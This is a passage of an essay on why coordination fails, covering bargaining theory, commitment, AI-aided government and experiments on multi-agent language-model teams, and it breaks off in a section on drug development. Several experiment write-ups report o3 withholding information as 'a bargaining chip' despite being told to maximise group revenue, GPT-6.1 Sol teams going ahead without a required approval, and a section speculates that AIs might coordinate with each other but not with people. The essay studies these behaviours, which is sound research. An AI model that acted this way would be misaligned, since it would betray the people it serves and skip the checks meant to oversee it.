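Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining procedure can ensure that a buyer and seller trade exactly when the buyer values the good more, if each knows only their own value, both are free to walk away and nobody subsidises the deal. The result holds when the two values are independent and vary continuously over overlapping ranges.

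To see why, suppose both sides name a price at the same moment and, if the buyer's price is higher, trade at the average of the two. A seller who names her true value could ask for 0.02 more and receive 0.01 more in every trade that still went ahead, losing only trades that were barely worth making. The buyer has the same reason to name a price that is too low. When each side responds as well as possible to the other, a seller with value s asks for ⅔s + ¼ and a buyer with value b offers ⅔b + 1/12. If s is 0.5 and b is 0.7, she asks for about 0.58 and he offers 0.55, so they don't trade, even though a price of 0.6 would have left each of them better off by 0.1.

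With these strategies they trade only when b exceeds s by at least 1/4. The difference x = b − s has density 1 − x when it is positive, so the average gain is the integral of x(1 − x) from 1/4 to 1, which is 9/64, or about 84% of 1/6. The pair miss 44% of worthwhile trades, but these are the ones with the least to gain.

Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better in this example. More intelligence won't help, because the calculation already assumes that both sides bargain perfectly. A subsidy could make them honest. If the buyer paid only s and the seller received b, neither could get a better price by lying, but somebody would have to cover the difference, which averages 1/6, as much as the trade itself produces. According to Myerson and Satterthwaite, no smaller subsidy would be enough.

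The loss can be larger with other distributions of values. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best procedure always achieves at least half of the possible gain, and in some cases barely more than half.

The theorem applies even if a trusted mediator runs the negotiation. Myerson and Satterthwaite's proof assumes a broker who hears both parties' values in confidence, then decides whether they trade and at what price. An AI mediator that never leaked a secret could fill this role well, but the parties would still have a reason to lie to it. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* proposes AI delegates that negotiate for their owners through a neutral AI mediator, and acknowledges that, because of such theorems, misleading the mediator will sometimes be profitable. Forethought hopes to design systems in which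 lying seldom helps, or doesn't help much.

AI could do more if it could check what the parties told it. Suppose a company says it can't afford to pay more than $5 million for a patent. An AI that inspected the company's accounts, confirmed or denied the claim and then deleted its copy would make it harder for the company to bluff. Agents might also agree to reveal information only if the other side did the same, which can make efficient deals possible, according to earlier research cited by *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025). But no accounts would show how much a family would need to be paid to leave its home.

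Another solution is to bring in more traders. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026) describes a simple procedure that gives up at most the least valuable of the profitable trades. With k profitable trades, it keeps at least 1 − 1/k of the total gain, so with 20 it keeps at least 95%. Forethought also suggests AI matchmakers to look for people with compatible wishes. These could make markets larger, which would help with the problem of secrets more than better bargaining would.

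Buyers and sellers can even do better when they know less about their own values, because they then have less to lie about. *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) gives an example in which the buyer learns only whether his value is above 1/3, and the seller only whether hers is below 2/3. They trade at a price of 1/2 if both answers are yes. On average they gain 4/27, or 89% of the ideal, compared with 84% when each knows their exact value. With up to four categories for each side, the best arrangement reaches 97.5%. An AI that helped each side work out exactly what the machine was worth to it could therefore leave them worse off, unless it also told them about each other.

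### Promises that nobody can enforce

Suppose a company could spend $60 million on a factory that would earn $100 million, and the government promises to take only $20 million in tax. Once the company has built the factory, the government could take $90 million. The company can't move the factory, so it would keep running it for the remaining $10 million. A company that foresees this won't build. Both sides would gain if the government could bind itself to the tax it promised. A less thoughtful company might at least have built the factory.

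Some commitments work only if they are conditional. In the prisoner's dilemma, if one player promises to cooperate whatever happens, the other can defect and collect 5. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a solution in which each player commits to cooperating on condition that the other has made the same commitment. The idea goes back to at least 1956, when Schelling wrote that a bargainer "must commit himself to a conditional choice", as *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) recounts.

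The hard part is showing the other side that the commitment is real. Computer programs may have an advantage here, because they can read each other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. One program cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. If both players submit it, each gets a payoff of 3. A player who switches to a program that defects gets only 1, because the two programs no longer match and the other one defects too.

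But a program that differed by one harmless line would also count as a stranger. Later researchers designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate, though so far this has worked only for programs written in a special logical language. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament that allowed programs of any kind. Analysing the opponent's code worked so badly that the top three programs ignored that code and played at random.

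Language models are much better at reading programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave them 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model of 2025 answered correctly about 88% of the time, even with the programs' names and comments removed.

Glass replaced the programs with short written strategies. In his game, one player decides whether to split a sum equally or keep it all, after seeing the other player's strategy, and a language model works out what each strategy implies. Among nine strategies, the winner was one that shares only with those that would share with it. The strategy of always keeping everything came last because only the strategy that shares with everybody shared with it. However, the game tested only nine strategies, and its payoffs favored cooperation, since receiving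 one share made up for giving away about five.

Even perfect transparency doesn't guarantee coordination. If each of two players shares only when the other would, both sharing and both refusing are consistent outcomes. The players still need some way to settle on sharing, which is again the problem of matching expectations.

People and organisations can't show one another their code. A government can publish its strategy today and change it next year. An AI agent's owner can display one program and run another, or replace the agent after the deal. Forethought suggests that secure AI systems could monitor a deal without revealing either side's secrets, but says the security needed for high-stakes uses doesn't exist yet. It also proposes cheap AI arbitrators, which could pay the winner of a dispute from money both sides had deposited in advance. This would work well for a late delivery, but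 if the loser owed more than the deposit, someone would still need the power to collect the rest. Forethought notes that courts would have to recognise the arbitrators' decisions.

### When people want different things

Sometimes people know what everybody wants and can make binding promises, but still disagree about what to do. Suppose three governments are voting on the clocks, and rank the options as follows:

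- The first prefers permanent summer time, then changing the clocks, then permanent winter time.
- The second prefers permanent winter time, then permanent summer time, then changing the clocks.
- The third prefers changing the clocks, then permanent winter time, then permanent summer time.

Two of the three governments prefer permanent summer time to changing the clocks, two prefer changing the clocks to permanent winter time, and two prefer permanent winter time to permanent summer time. Whatever they choose, a majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in the eighteenth century. Reasoning can't find the option that the majority wants, because no such option exists. The governments need a rule for deciding and have to accept its results.

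Many disagreements come partly from misunderstanding, and AI can help with that part. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a trial of a system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on political questions. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might support, and another model predicted which draft the members would like best. The members criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it. Members preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. However, the human mediators were not professionals, and nobody had to give anything up by endorsing a statement.

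Forethought would build on this with a system that privately interviews between 3 and 300 people, maps where they agree and differ, and revises a proposal until enough of them can accept it. Language models have improved a lot since the trial, so the drafts would probably be better now. In Boston, such a system might have found out early that parents feared paying for more childcare. It could then have suggested a smaller change to the timetable, or money for after-school clubs. If some families still preferred the old timetable to every alternative, the district would have had to overrule them or keep it.

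One possible solution is to pay people to accept a change. The economist Ronald Coase is known for arguing that people would bargain their way to an efficient outcome, whoever held the legal rights, if there were no *transaction costs*, which are the costs of finding partners, bargaining, and checking and enforcing agreements. Séb Krier has proposed that personal AI agents could make these costs so low that millions of people could settle their conflicts directly. For example, a power company's agent might negotiate with the agents of every household along a planned power line and pay the most to those who minded most.

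If bargaining took less time and money, many more such deals would be possible, but each household would still have a reason to exaggerate how much it minded. *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining* (McKelvey and Page, 2000) extends Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem to cases like this. It finds that, under fairly simple assumptions about preferences, even the best possible procedure is biased towards leaving things as they are when the size of people's gains and losses is private. So some worthwhile power lines would remain unbuilt even if the agents negotiated instantly and for free.

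A neighbour might also refuse any sum, because she objects to the power line itself or thinks the company has no right to ask. Law and politics usually settle such cases by determining whose refusal counts. In *Government is a messy job* (2026), Fernando Monge stands by his earlier description of governments as essentially machines for processing information, but adds that they also arbitrate between conflicting interests, build coalitions and answer for their decisions. If a town wants to decide for itself whether to have a power line, an AI that makes the decision for it does not give the town what it wants, even if the decision is correct.

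### Will coordination improve along with intelligence?

All these tools might arrive automatically as AI becomes more capable. Some people who worry about AI expect advanced systems to coordinate so well that they act as a single agent, perhaps against humanity. Matthew Barnett, who has written about AI forecasting, disagrees. He thinks some AIs will eventually coordinate much better than people do, but that this won't follow automatically from their becoming more intelligent than people. He expects the ability to grow gradually and to vary between AIs. He also expects AI systems to be only modestly better than people at coordinating when people hand over control to them.

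The causes above mostly support him on the word "automatically". Better reasoning solves a planner's equations, but it leads players to defect in the prisoner's dilemma and leaves the buyer and seller with 84% of their possible gain. To do better, AIs would need something besides intelligence, such as verified access to each other's code, a shared history or a way to enforce promises. A commenter on the forum post about a coordination explosion is even more pessimistic, suggesting that coordination problems will probably be solved last, if ever, because people have tried so hard for so long.

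But people have never been able to copy themselves or inspect each other's minds, so their record of coordinating is a poor guide to what AIs could do. A very capable AI might also invent the missing tools. Barnett's claim that coordination will improve gradually therefore seems less certain than his claim that it won't improve automatically. A reliable way for one AI to verify what another is running could spread quickly, and the agents using it might suddenly coordinate much better with each other, though not with people.

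Barnett also thinks that laws, trade and compromise emerge fairly reliably among agents with different values and different amounts of power, because working within a legal system usually leaves them better off than fighting. If he is right, AIs would have reasons to use human institutions even after they became better than people at coordinating.

### A government agency with better tools

Nick Caputo, who studies AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, has argued that government bureaucracy may grow alongside powerful AI. He says a large society relies on bureaucracy to notice what is happening, think about it, make decisions and keep records. He thinks AI could improve all of these and make an agency's decisions easier to examine. James Broughel, an economist who studies regulation, replied in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026) that he suspects officials' incentives hold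 government back more than the quality of its information does. If so, AI will help agencies do more of what they already do and justify it more impressively.

In Marschak and Radner's terms, Caputo's case is strongest if an agency and the public are a team. If a safety agency wants to prevent as many accidents as it can for a given cost but can't read all the accident reports, an AI that reads them will help. If the agency mainly wants to protect its budget, it can use the same AI to search the reports for whatever supports the rule it has already chosen.

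Broughel's main example is the American procedure for making federal rules. An agency publishes a proposed rule, anyone may comment on it, and a court can strike the rule down if the agency ignores a significant comment. Writing a good comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time. The expense favoured large companies, but it also gave officials reason to think that the writer had something at stake and something worth saying. AI makes an expert-sounding comment almost free, so officials can no longer infer either of these things from a polished comment.

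Suppose an official thinks the comments are worth reading only if at least one in ten contains something new. If 20 out of 100 do, she reads them. If AI adds 900 empty comments that look equally expert, only one in 50 is useful, and she stops. People with something to contribute then have less reason to write. Broughel compares this to George Akerlof's market for "lemons", in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, so the owners of good cars stop selling them. An agency could use AI to find the 20 useful comments. That should work for a comment that points out an arithmetic error, but the AI may not be able to tell whether a factory owner has inflated his estimate of what a rule will cost him.

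Other public services already seem to have this problem. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which AI may have caused a surge in claims, complaints or requests. Some German social courts attribute most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-generated claims. Some of the extra claims may come from people who were always entitled to help but couldn't manage the paperwork. Schmitz and colleagues expect that governments can stop most surges. But the quickest remedies, such as fees, can also shut out people who need the service.

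In *The end to governing in prose* (2026), Tom Loosemore, who writes about digital government, notes that most British public services wait for people to make a claim and then decide whether to believe them. He suggests that the government could instead, with people's consent, use what it already knows about them to tell them what it thinks they are owed. Claimants would then have fewer opportunities to exaggerate, and officials would have less to read. However, the state would need rules that a machine can apply, and people would need to trust it enough to let it combine their records.

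None of this changes what officials want. Broughel argues that the reasoning an agency publishes may not be the reasoning it used, so an AI that made the published version clearer could produce what Caputo, summarising him, calls "scrutability theater". Broughel's claim that the public process is largely a formality may go too far. He cites a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, in which almost all of 52 offices said that comments had led to at least some substantive changes in final rules. The offices were describing their own behaviour, but the finding suggests that officials sometimes act on what they learn.

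In a note published with Broughel's essay, Caputo replies that AI might change the incentives too, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to check agencies' decisions. Whether this works depends on what happens to an agency that fails the check. Suppose an agency exaggerates the benefits of its rules, and AI raises the agency's chance of being caught from 5% to 50%. If Congress would respond by cutting the agency's budget by $10 million, the expected penalty rises from $500,000 to $5 million. If nobody would penalize the agency, the expected penalty is zero with or without AI.

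Caputo accepts that legal reforms are probably necessary, and Broughel wants reforms that would make agencies accountable for outcomes, so they disagree less than they seem to. Caputo's reply is most convincing for the courts, since judges can already strike down badly justified rules and may lack only the time or expertise to find them. It is less convincing for Congress, whose members may have wanted the rule regardless of the evidence.

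## Experiments that vary reasoning ability and coordination separately

Caputo and Broughel can't easily test whether better analysis or better incentives would do more for government. Nobody can give one agency cleverer staff and another agency different rules while keeping everything else the same. Groups of AI agents are much easier to experiment on, because a researcher can swap in a stronger model or change the rules while holding the other fixed.

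### Sixteen clue cards

*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) varies reasoning ability and coordination separately. In one task, a group of agents has to find the correct answer among twelve options, labelled A to L. Sixteen cards each carry a clue, for example that the answer is neither E nor K. Each agent sees only some of the cards, and none can work out the answer from those alone.

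Some of the groups followed rules that required each agent to copy its clues into a standard form. Software checked every copy against the card the agent saw, and the copies that passed went into one table. A final agent then answered from the table. When four agents held four different cards each, the table contained all sixteen clues, and a group running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), got every answer right. Groups running on Llama 3.3 70B, which has 70 billion, had the same cards and called the model equally often, but they had no table. They scored 58 percentage points lower, at about 42%.

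A model of any size can't deduce anything from a clue it never receives, just as Hayek's planner can't allow for a failing freezer that nobody has told her about. Han also tried dealing fewer cards. With three agents holding two cards each, the table contained an average of 36% of the decisive clues, and the small model was right 26% of the time. With four cards each, the table contained an average of 76% of the clues, and the small model was right 96% of the time. So the 58-point gap mostly measures the effect of the missing clues and is little evidence of how well the larger model reasons. But someone who saw only the wrong answers might well have paid for a bigger model.

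### Breaking the rules on purpose

An added procedure can raise a score for incidental reasons, such as giving the model more attempts or tidier input. To rule these out, Han tested the rules in two versions, one intact and one with the useful part broken. In another task, public credentials show which agent is an expert on which subject, so that evidence on a subject comes from an agent that understands it. In the broken version, the agents follow the same steps, but the credentials no longer show which agent knows what.

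Suppose the rules raise accuracy from 40% to 90% with true credentials, and from 40% to 50% with meaningless ones. Then 10 points of the gain come from having any procedure at all, and the other 40 come from the credentials. Han credits the rules with only those 40 points.

The same method works for false information. In one experiment, several reports repeated the same wrong hint. Voting and debate didn't help because the repeated mistake looked like agreement. With rules that checked each claim against the original record, the 8-billion-parameter group scored 68 points higher than the 70-billion-parameter group. In a more controlled test, one report had the correct format but misstated a clue. A system that checked only the format accepted the report, while also checking the content raised accuracy by 50 points.

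Stronger models can make some rules redundant. Han gave Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 three other tasks in which, without the rules, the models had to do the same work themselves, such as noticing that a later observation replaces an earlier one. The rules still helped DeepSeek a lot and Gemini somewhat, but they added nothing for Claude. Each task had only ten trials, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. The pattern makes sense, though, because a model that reasons well enough can organise the information it has been given, as long as it receives that information in the first place.

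Penalties have a different weakness, since they depend on auditors detecting false reports. In Han's simulation with programmed agents, some of which misreport for private gain, auditing 10% of the reports raised the group's accuracy from 27% to 54%, while giving the agents better private information instead raised it to 40%. But when auditors couldn't tell a fabricated report from an honest one, none of the four penalty sizes had any effect. Han also gave language models the chance to lie, but they never did in 2,400 decisions, so the result about penalties comes only from the simulation.

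### The same fishing fleets with different signals

In *Intelligence is in the Interaction*, Chopra (2026) kept the model fixed and changed only how the agents communicated. The experiment copies Fishbanks, a game in which teams run fishing companies that share an ocean. John Sterman of MIT ran the game with people for more than thirty years, and they usually wiped out the fish. In Chopra's version, six AI agents played 35 rounds, each trying to maximise its own catch.

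In one version, the agents told their neighbours what they had decided and why. In the other, each agent also sent a conditional signal, for example that it would hold back if others did, and software combined these signals before anyone's next decision. Both groups fished the stock down from about 2,500 fish to under 200. The first group's stock never recovered, because whenever some companies held back, another fished harder. It stood at 29 fish, while the second group's stock recovered to 701 because its companies cut back at roughly the same time as each other. The second group's companies also caught 30% more fish and earned 74% more money than the first group's.

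Chopra writes of coordination failure that "Better reasoning doesn't fix it." The experiment can't support that claim, because it didn't test a better reasoner. Chopra also belongs to the project that developed and is promoting the signalling system, and the article doesn't report how many times the game was run. The article does give an example of Schelling's point about expectations, since an agent that knows the fish need a rest still has to know when the others will stop.

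### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests agents that, unlike fishing companies, have no reason to compete. Ten agents running on the same model each have two tasks to finish at any time. Each task needs four of the hundred pieces of information that the agents hold between them, and a public directory lists who has what. Agents lose nothing by sending a copy, and all of them are instructed to maximise the whole group's revenue. A simple program that always asks, answers and submits finished about 204 tasks in 20 rounds. OpenAI's o3 finished 34, or 17% of that, while the company's weaker o3-mini finished 103, or 50%.

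A group can do badly because its agents don't ask for what they need, or because they don't send what others ask for. The researchers separated these failures by automating one side of the exchange at a time. When software answered every request, the agents only had to ask for the right things and submit finished tasks, so a low score meant they lacked the ability. When software made every request, the agents mainly had to decide whether to answer, so a low score was supposed to mean they were withholding.

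The table gives results for five of the eight models. The first three columns of figures show tasks finished as a share of the simple program's total. The last two show how much the number of finished tasks rose when the researchers added step-by-step instructions, and when they added a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece shared.

| Model | Unaided | Software answers | Software asks | Gain from instructions | Gain from bonus |
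|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% | 83% | 191% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% | 25% | 20% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 95% | 19% | 99% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 26% | 86% | 21% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% | 2% | 1% |

When requests were guaranteed an answer, o3 was nearly perfect, so it understood the task. But it did badly when other agents depended on it. o3 talked about withholding information or gaining leverage in 39% of the private notes it wrote before acting, compared with 0.1% for o3-mini. In one note, it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Models' notes don't always reflect what drives their choices, but o3 also answered only 60% of requests, while o3-mini answered 95%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the opposite problem, because it was good at answering requests but bad at making them.

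The method doesn't separate the two failures as cleanly as Yadav and colleagues suggest. When software requested information on its behalf, o3-mini had less to do, but its score fell from 50% to 17%, partly because it submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the information, down from 95%. Failing to submit those tasks isn't withholding information, and the many automatic requests may have interfered with the model's work.

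The remedies that helped each model matched its diagnosed problem only roughly. A small bonus for sharing nearly tripled o3's output, as expected if it had been holding back, but this only raised it to the level o3-mini reached without help. GPT-5-mini also looks in the table as if it was withholding, but it gained more from being told exactly what to do than from the bonus. A third remedy, hiding how much revenue the other agents had earned, more than doubled the output of the weakest model, GPT-4.1-mini, but seemed to make Claude Sonnet 4 somewhat worse.

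Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation, because the correlation across their eight models was only 0.16. Eight models are too few to establish that, since the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The comparison of o3 with o3-mini supports the narrower claim that a more capable model can cooperate much worse.

### Do stronger models lose less by working together?

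In *The Collaboration Tax*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on 32 puzzles, such as mazes and meeting schedules. A single model can usually solve most of these puzzles. The researchers split each puzzle in two, gave the halves to two copies of the same model and let the copies talk for up to 50 exchanges. The "collaboration tax" is the score of one model with the whole puzzle minus the score of the pair.

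On average, pairs scored 28% lower than the single model. The weakest models lost about half their score, and stronger ones lost less. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did better in pairs than alone on one family of puzzles, which included scheduling. Sun and colleagues report that the loss falls with capability without exception. Their chart sorts the models by the size of the loss, so the perfect ordering is weaker evidence than it seems, but the overall trend is clear.

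To check whether combining two half-puzzles is hard in itself, they also gave one agent both halves, still in their separate forms. It kept 93% to 99% of its full score, so most of the loss came from having to combine the halves with a partner. Failed pairs invented facts, didn't ask each other questions, or agreed on an answer without checking it. In one maze, an agent drew a combined map before its partner had told it anything useful, and swapped the rows and columns of its own walls. Telling agents to cite a source for each fact, ask questions, write out the combined picture and recheck the answer recovered about 38% of the loss.

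Stronger models lose less in these puzzles, but o3 did far worse than o3-mini at sharing information. The most likely explanation is that the two experiments test different things. In the puzzles, both copies work towards a single score, which makes them a team in Marschak and Radner's sense. They fail through mistakes that a more capable model makes less often. In the information game, each agent also had its own revenue, shown on a public board, and o3 started bargaining. Better reasoning doesn't remove the tendency to bargain, which probably depends on how a developer trained the model. The two studies have only one model in common, GPT-4.1-mini, so comparing their results can't test this explanation.

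Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could leave notes for each other in a shared store. GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 trials and GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's cheapest models, in 45 of 49, but a model from Google's more expensive Pro tier never did. In the main experiment, the difference lay mainly in whether agents wrote anything in the store, and writing a note doesn't take much intelligence.

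### Adding more agents

*CooperBench* gave two coding agents one new feature each to add to the same program. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other, and their changes had to fit together and pass the tests for both features. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that wrote both features. Messaging helped the agents avoid editing the same lines but didn't raise their success rate. The researchers read 50 failed runs closely. The most common cause of failure, in 42% of them, was that an agent carried on as if its partner's work didn't exist, even though the partner had clearly described it.

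In a smaller run of 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that fall may have occurred because larger groups had more features to get right. If each agent added one feature, and each feature had the same independent chance of working, success would drop from 68.6% to 57% and then 47% even without any coordination problems. The actual figures are lower, so agents in larger groups probably did interfere with each other's work. *CoCoBench* (2026), which tests planning for simulated physical tasks, found a smaller decline as groups grew, from 48.8% to 45.8% to 43.1%. Strong models such as GPT-5.6-sol held fairly steady, while one small model's success rate fell by more than half.

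CooperBench (2026) has since published a rerun with GPT-5.5. One agent alone passed 56% of the tasks, and a plain pair passed 51%. Pairs passed 61% when one agent led and merged both pieces of work, and the two shared a task list and a notepad. In a trial on about 50 tasks, removing the notepad cut the number passed from 31 to 15, and removing the task list cut it to 20. Removing the formal protocol for using these tools did not lower the number passed.

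The loss from pairing was therefore much smaller with GPT-5.5 than with GPT-5. The better model may explain part of the improvement, but the newer pairs could also copy each other's code directly, which the original pairs couldn't. Copying sometimes backfired, and in about a third of cases both agents ended up with identical code, typically missing one of the two features.

A CooperBench-style comparison using Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that a newer model alone doesn't fix poor coordination. *Relic* (2026), which describes a system for organising groups of agents, reports that one agent solved 26 of 47 tasks, an ordinary pair solved 13, and a pair using the system solved 28. The model was the same each time, so better organisation accounts for the rise from 13 to 28. Most of that rise only recovered what was lost by splitting the work, since one agent alone solved almost as many tasks as the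 organised pair. A manager who could have given the whole job to one agent would have gained little from the system.

### Agents that serve different people

Work sometimes has to be split among agents. A patient's agent and a clinic's other callers may have different interests, and no single agent speaks for all of them. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied this using models from the second half of 2026. It compared a coordinator, a single agent that served everyone, with teams in which each person had a separate agent.

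In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs. The coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5, while teams whose members could talk to each other achieved 30%. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from 4 to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Teams of four and eight outperformed the coordinator when they were given a leader with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first. Apparently the teams without a leader had done worse because no agent thought it was its job to set priorities for the group, not because the agents lacked intelligence.

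In another setting, urgent patients call a clinic that has no free appointments. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, GPT-5.6-sol was the best coordinator of the five models, with a success rate of 93%, but its team managed only 57%. This was the largest drop for any of the models, even though GPT-5.6-sol was the most able reasoner. When each patient gave all the facts in one call, the drop was only from 97% to 93%.

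Clearer instructions helped here too. They told agents not to put off urgent patients with alternatives, to act on information from relatives, and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, Opus 5's teams rose from 71% to 95%, above its coordinator's 84%. The comparison isn't fair, because the coordinator might also have improved with a firmer booking policy.

The simplest remedy came from a setting in which personal assistants place group orders. An agent would often check out before reading a message from another agent. The other agent had sent the message in at least 94% of cases, but the agent placing the order had seen it in only about half to two thirds of cases. Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed orders with software that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, which left the agents' intelligence and goals unchanged. With Opus 5, 73% of these reruns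 honoured the request, compared with 46% of reruns without the software.

All these experiments make better rules look easier to adopt than they usually are. The researchers could appoint a leader by adding a line to the agents' instructions. Outside a laboratory, 16 people would have to agree to let someone else's agent decide whose job gets cancelled. Paliskara and colleagues acknowledge that shared workspaces may have no such leader. The experiments can show that a group would do better under a certain rule, but the obstacle for the Boston parents and the EU's governments was agreeing to accept one.

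### Agents that need approval

*SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) does give agents the power to refuse. Its four or five agents represent people in a software company, such as a programmer, a reviewer and the person in charge of testing. Each has private records, and a change needs approval from several agents. The benchmark scores whether the team followed the procedure separately from whether its code worked.

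More capable models followed the procedure far more often. Claude Opus 4.7 completed it in 85% of the scenarios, and the much weaker Qwen3-32B in 4%. But completing it often didn't produce working code. The final round of testing had three models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The best team fixed the problem in only 35% of scenarios, and between 63% and 81% of the runs that had collected every approval ended with code that failed the official tests. In those runs, coordination was no longer the obstacle. The agents worked from a cut-down copy of the code, typically about 116 lines, which may have made some of the bugs harder to fix.

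When an approver couldn't open its own records, Opus 5.5 teams waited for approval until they ran out of turns, while GPT-6.1 Sol teams usually went ahead without it. Neither response seems more intelligent than the other. Waiting can block a harmless change, and going ahead defeats the purpose of having an approver, so the better choice depends on how much damage an unapproved change could do.

### Experiments on people

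Experiments on people can vary reasoning ability only by sorting participants by it. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos (2019) gave volunteers a test of abstract reasoning and divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups. People then played the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly within their groups, with a 75% chance of another round each time. Both kinds of group cooperated about equally often at first, but cooperation rose until it was almost universal in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones.

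When the researchers changed the rules to make another round less likely, the difference between the groups disappeared. Higher-scoring people were therefore not simply nicer, but better at seeing when cooperation would benefit them later and at acting on it consistently. Intelligence improved coordination a great deal under one set of rules and not at all under the other, so intelligence and the rules were complements in this experiment. For some of Han's tasks they were substitutes, since a strong enough model could succeed without the rules. Sorting people by test score isn't quite the same as making them more intelligent, because high scorers may differ in other ways, such as education, though the researchers checked that the groups were otherwise similar.

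Another line of research measures the intelligence of groups directly. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, a range of tasks such as brainstorming, solving puzzles and dividing scarce resources. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, much as individuals do on mental tests, and a single factor accounted for over 40% of the variation in performance. This factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and slightly more with their skill at reading emotions from photographs of eyes (0.26). Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower on it.

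These results became famous as evidence that a group's intelligence has little to do with its members' intelligence. But social skill doesn't explain much either, since a correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the differences between groups. In three studies with 312 people, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found that individual intelligence explained about 80% of the differences between groups, and that taking turns to speak made no detectable difference. In the same year, Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from the original research and later studies and found little support for a general factor of group intelligence. They suggested that a few groups that weren't trying on any task could have produced the pattern.

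Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups in *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups*. They found a general factor of collective intelligence, and how a group worked together predicted it better than its members' individual skill did. With so many groups, the factor's existence looks fairly secure, although two of the researchers, Woolley and Thomas Malone, had proposed it themselves in 2010. The claim about working together is harder to judge because the researchers observed how groups worked and didn't assign them to work well or badly. A group may share out the work smoothly because its members find the tasks easy.

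Experiments on "hidden profiles" avoid that problem because the researchers decide who knows what. They give a group enough facts to identify the best option, such as the best of three job candidates, but divide the facts so that each member's share suggests the wrong one. This is the human version of the clue cards. Han cites a review of 65 such studies, which found that groups spend most of their discussion on facts that everyone already has, and that they are far less likely to choose correctly than groups whose members each receive all the facts. Members of both kinds of group are equally able and free to talk, so the groups with divided facts could solve the problem by asking each member what they know.

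## What limits progress in medicine, software and AI research

In real industries, we have to infer what limited progress from how long each step took, what it cost, and what happened when somebody changed it, because nobody can rerun the development of a drug the way researchers rerun an experiment on AI agents.

### Where a new drug spends its time

A drug company first looks for a molecule that acts on a disease and tests it on cells and animals. It then runs three phases of trials on people. Phase I mainly tests safety, Phase II tests for signs that the drug works, and Phase III measures its effect in hundreds or thousands of patients. Finally, a regulator reviews the results.

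| Step | Average time | Share of projects that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | 5.5 years | 65% |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 48% |
| Phase II | 3.6 years | 71% |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | 42% |
| Approval | 1.3 years | 9% |

The top row uses a 2010 estimate by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drugmaker Eli Lilly. The other rows come from a count of drug programmes between 2011 and 2020 by BIO, a biotechnology trade association. About 8% of the drugs that entered Phase I reached the market. The trial phases add up to about nine years, while Teslo puts them at about seven years and more than $1 billion per drug. Cost estimates differ a lot because the cost of each approved drug has to include the many that failed. Paul and colleagues attributed 63% of the spending to trials, 32% to discovery and 5% to the application for approval.

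If AI made discovery instantaneous, a drug that now takes 16 years to develop would take 10.5, so development would be about 1.5 times as fast. Instant approval would save little more than a year. But the regulator also decides what evidence the trials have to produce, so its effect on development goes beyond the time it spends on approval.

Drug discovery is slow mostly because researchers lack knowledge, such as which of the body's thousands of proteins to target. Clinical trials are slow partly because of biology, since a drug meant to slow Alzheimer's disease may need more than a year to show any difference. The need for agreement also delays them, because every hospital has to negotiate a contract, an ethics board has to accept the plan, and enough patients have to volunteer. Companies need large trials partly because nobody knows enough to predict the results.

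Manufacturing usually causes little delay for an ordinary pill, because the company can prepare for it during the trials. But it can be the hardest step for treatments made from living cells or made for a single patient.

### What better prediction would save

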